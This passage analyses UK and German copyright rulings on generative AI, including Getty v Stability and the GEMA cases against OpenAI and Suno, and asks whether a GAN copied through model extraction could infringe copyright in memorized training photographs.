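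The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an infringing copy doesn't have to be a physical object and that downloading could count as importing. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point, rejecting Getty's argument that it was enough for the developer to make infringing copies while producing the weights. She contrasted the weights with a memory chip in a 2004 case, which held a copy of a game's data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of Getty's photographs.

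An expert witness supported this conclusion by comparing file sizes. One of the datasets used for the model was about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version were 3.44 gigabytes, or about 1/64,000 of that size. The dataset had more than five billion images, so the weights amounted to less than one byte per image.

The comparison would be much less convincing for a small GAN. A generator with 20 million four-byte weights takes up 80 megabytes. The 202,599 CelebA photographs at 64 by 64 pixels take up about 2.5 gigabytes uncompressed, only about 31 times as much. The generator therefore has nearly 400 bytes of weights per photograph, enough for a crude thumbnail. Its size alone doesn't rule out that it stores photographs, though this doesn't show that it stores any.

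The ruling also depended on Getty not alleging that the weights contained any of its photographs. The judge had no evidence that they did, although the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* therefore questions the judge's description of the appeal as purely about the law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty is also suing in California, in a case that Mills & Reeve describe as still at the pre-trial stage.

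In the Munich case, GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. When GEMA simply asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, it reproduced them, either exactly or with small changes. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court decided that the model contained reproductions of the lyrics because people could get them back out. Comparing the originals with ChatGPT's answers was enough evidence, even without knowing exactly what was in the training data. CMS adds that the court found it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters.

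OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that the exception covers collecting and preparing the data, but not training that leaves recognizable works in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because simple requests were enough to produce them. If a user deliberately provokes a model into reproducing a work, responsibility may pass to the user. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

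The same court took a similar approach to music in *GEMA v. Suno* (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), ruling on 31 July 2026 largely against Suno, whose AI system generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain a recognizable work. The court also ruled on training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair-use defence. That judgment isn't final either, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

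The EU's Court of Justice may soon give national courts some guidance. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) describes an opinion by Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, in its first case on generative AI. Szpunar suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright (*AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, Law360). The opinion, published on 3 November, doesn't bind the judges.

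### What the rulings would mean for a copied GAN

Suppose a developer trains a GAN on photographs without permission, and an attacker then copies the GAN. The table shows whether each finished model would probably be an infringing copy of the photographs under the High Court's reasoning, Getty's proposed interpretation, and the Munich court's reasoning.

| Model | High Court | Getty's interpretation | Munich court |
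|---|---|---|---|
| Target, no photographs memorized | No | Yes | No |
| Copy trained only on generated images, no photographs memorized | No | No | No |
| Copy trained partly on the real photographs, none memorized | No | Yes | No |
| Copy that can reproduce a recognizable photograph | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

A win for Getty on appeal would affect the target more than a copy trained only on generated images, because the developer reproduced real photographs to train the target. An attacker who added real photographs to improve accuracy would lose this advantage. Under Getty's interpretation, the attacker would also have to bring the copy into the UK to infringe. The High Court found that using a model through a service hosted abroad doesn't import it.

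The Munich approach could make an attacker liable for a photograph they never knowingly possessed. The photographer would only need to show that the copied model produces it. This is harder with a GAN than with a chatbot, because users can't request a particular photograph from a face generator by name. The photographer could search for a latent code that produces a close match, but this would be weak evidence because GAN inversion can often approximate a photograph that the generator never trained on. A near-copy found among images generated from random codes would be stronger evidence.

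### Could memorized photographs pass to a copy?

If the training distribution is a finite set of photographs, the ideal GAN generator would, in theory, memorize them and output nothing else. Real generators fall short of this ideal and usually produce new images.

If a target had memorized all 202,599 CelebA photographs and produced each one equally often, 50,000 requests would return about 44,000 different ones, giving an attacker more than a fifth of the dataset before training a model. A more realistic target might have memorized only a few photographs. If one of them appeared once in every thousand outputs, the attacker's training set would contain about 50 near-copies of it.

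The experts in the Getty case presumed that duplicates in the training data were the main cause of memorization. A copy could therefore learn this photograph even more thoroughly than the target did. Images can also be memorized because they are unusual, but those are less likely to reach the copy. A photograph that appears once in a million outputs has only about a 5% chance of being in a sample of 50,000, and Hu and Pang's copies tended to lose rare kinds of image.

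Accuracy extraction could increase or reduce the risk. A perfect discriminator would detect that the target generates the memorized photograph too often. If the photograph appears once in CelebA but in one of every thousand outputs, its ratio r(x) would be about 0.005, so the filter would reject nearly all the near-copies. But a discriminator that had memorized the photograph would let more of them through. Adding real photographs clearly increases the risk, because the copy can then memorize them directly.

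Researchers have tested parts of this process. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found near-copies of training pictures among the outputs of both GANs and diffusion models, though fewer from the GANs. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* found that diffusion models trained repeatedly on generated images increasingly reproduced those images instead of making new ones. In Hu and Pang's chain of SNGANs, a hidden fingerprint partly survived the first round of copying and then faded. A whole face is a much stronger pattern than a fingerprint, so it may survive better.

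None of these experiments tested whether an extracted GAN reproduces photographs that its target memorized. A researcher could test this by repeating some photographs many times in a target's training data, then counting near-copies of them in the outputs of the target and of the GANs extracted by each attack. A second target, trained without those photographs, would show how many apparent matches occur by chance.

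### Owners, artists and defenders of learning

Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in the Munich case that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset and don't store particular works. A developer who trains a model on OpenAI's images could make the same argument about the new model. An owner who wants to stop such copying while defending its own training has a stronger case under contract or trade-secret law than under copyright.

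Artists and other rights holders object to companies training models on their work without a licence. GEMA's *Europe's first landmark ruling on AI* says that OpenAI should have acquired the rights to the lyrics it used. Extraction makes licensing harder to enforce, because an attacker can benefit from a photographer's work without asking for the photographs. If the target's owner paid for a licence, it wouldn't normally cover the attacker's copy of the model. But if that copy has learned only general patterns, the photographer may have no copyright claim against the attacker.

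In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to incidental memorization and to temporary copies made during training. He also thinks the ruling undermines the purpose of the EU's exception for text and data mining. His argument concerns training on existing works, but it would apply at least as well to training a GAN on generated faces that have no author. It would be less persuasive if that GAN regularly produced a recognizable photograph, since the photographer would lose control of the picture whether or not anyone had meant the model to memorize it.
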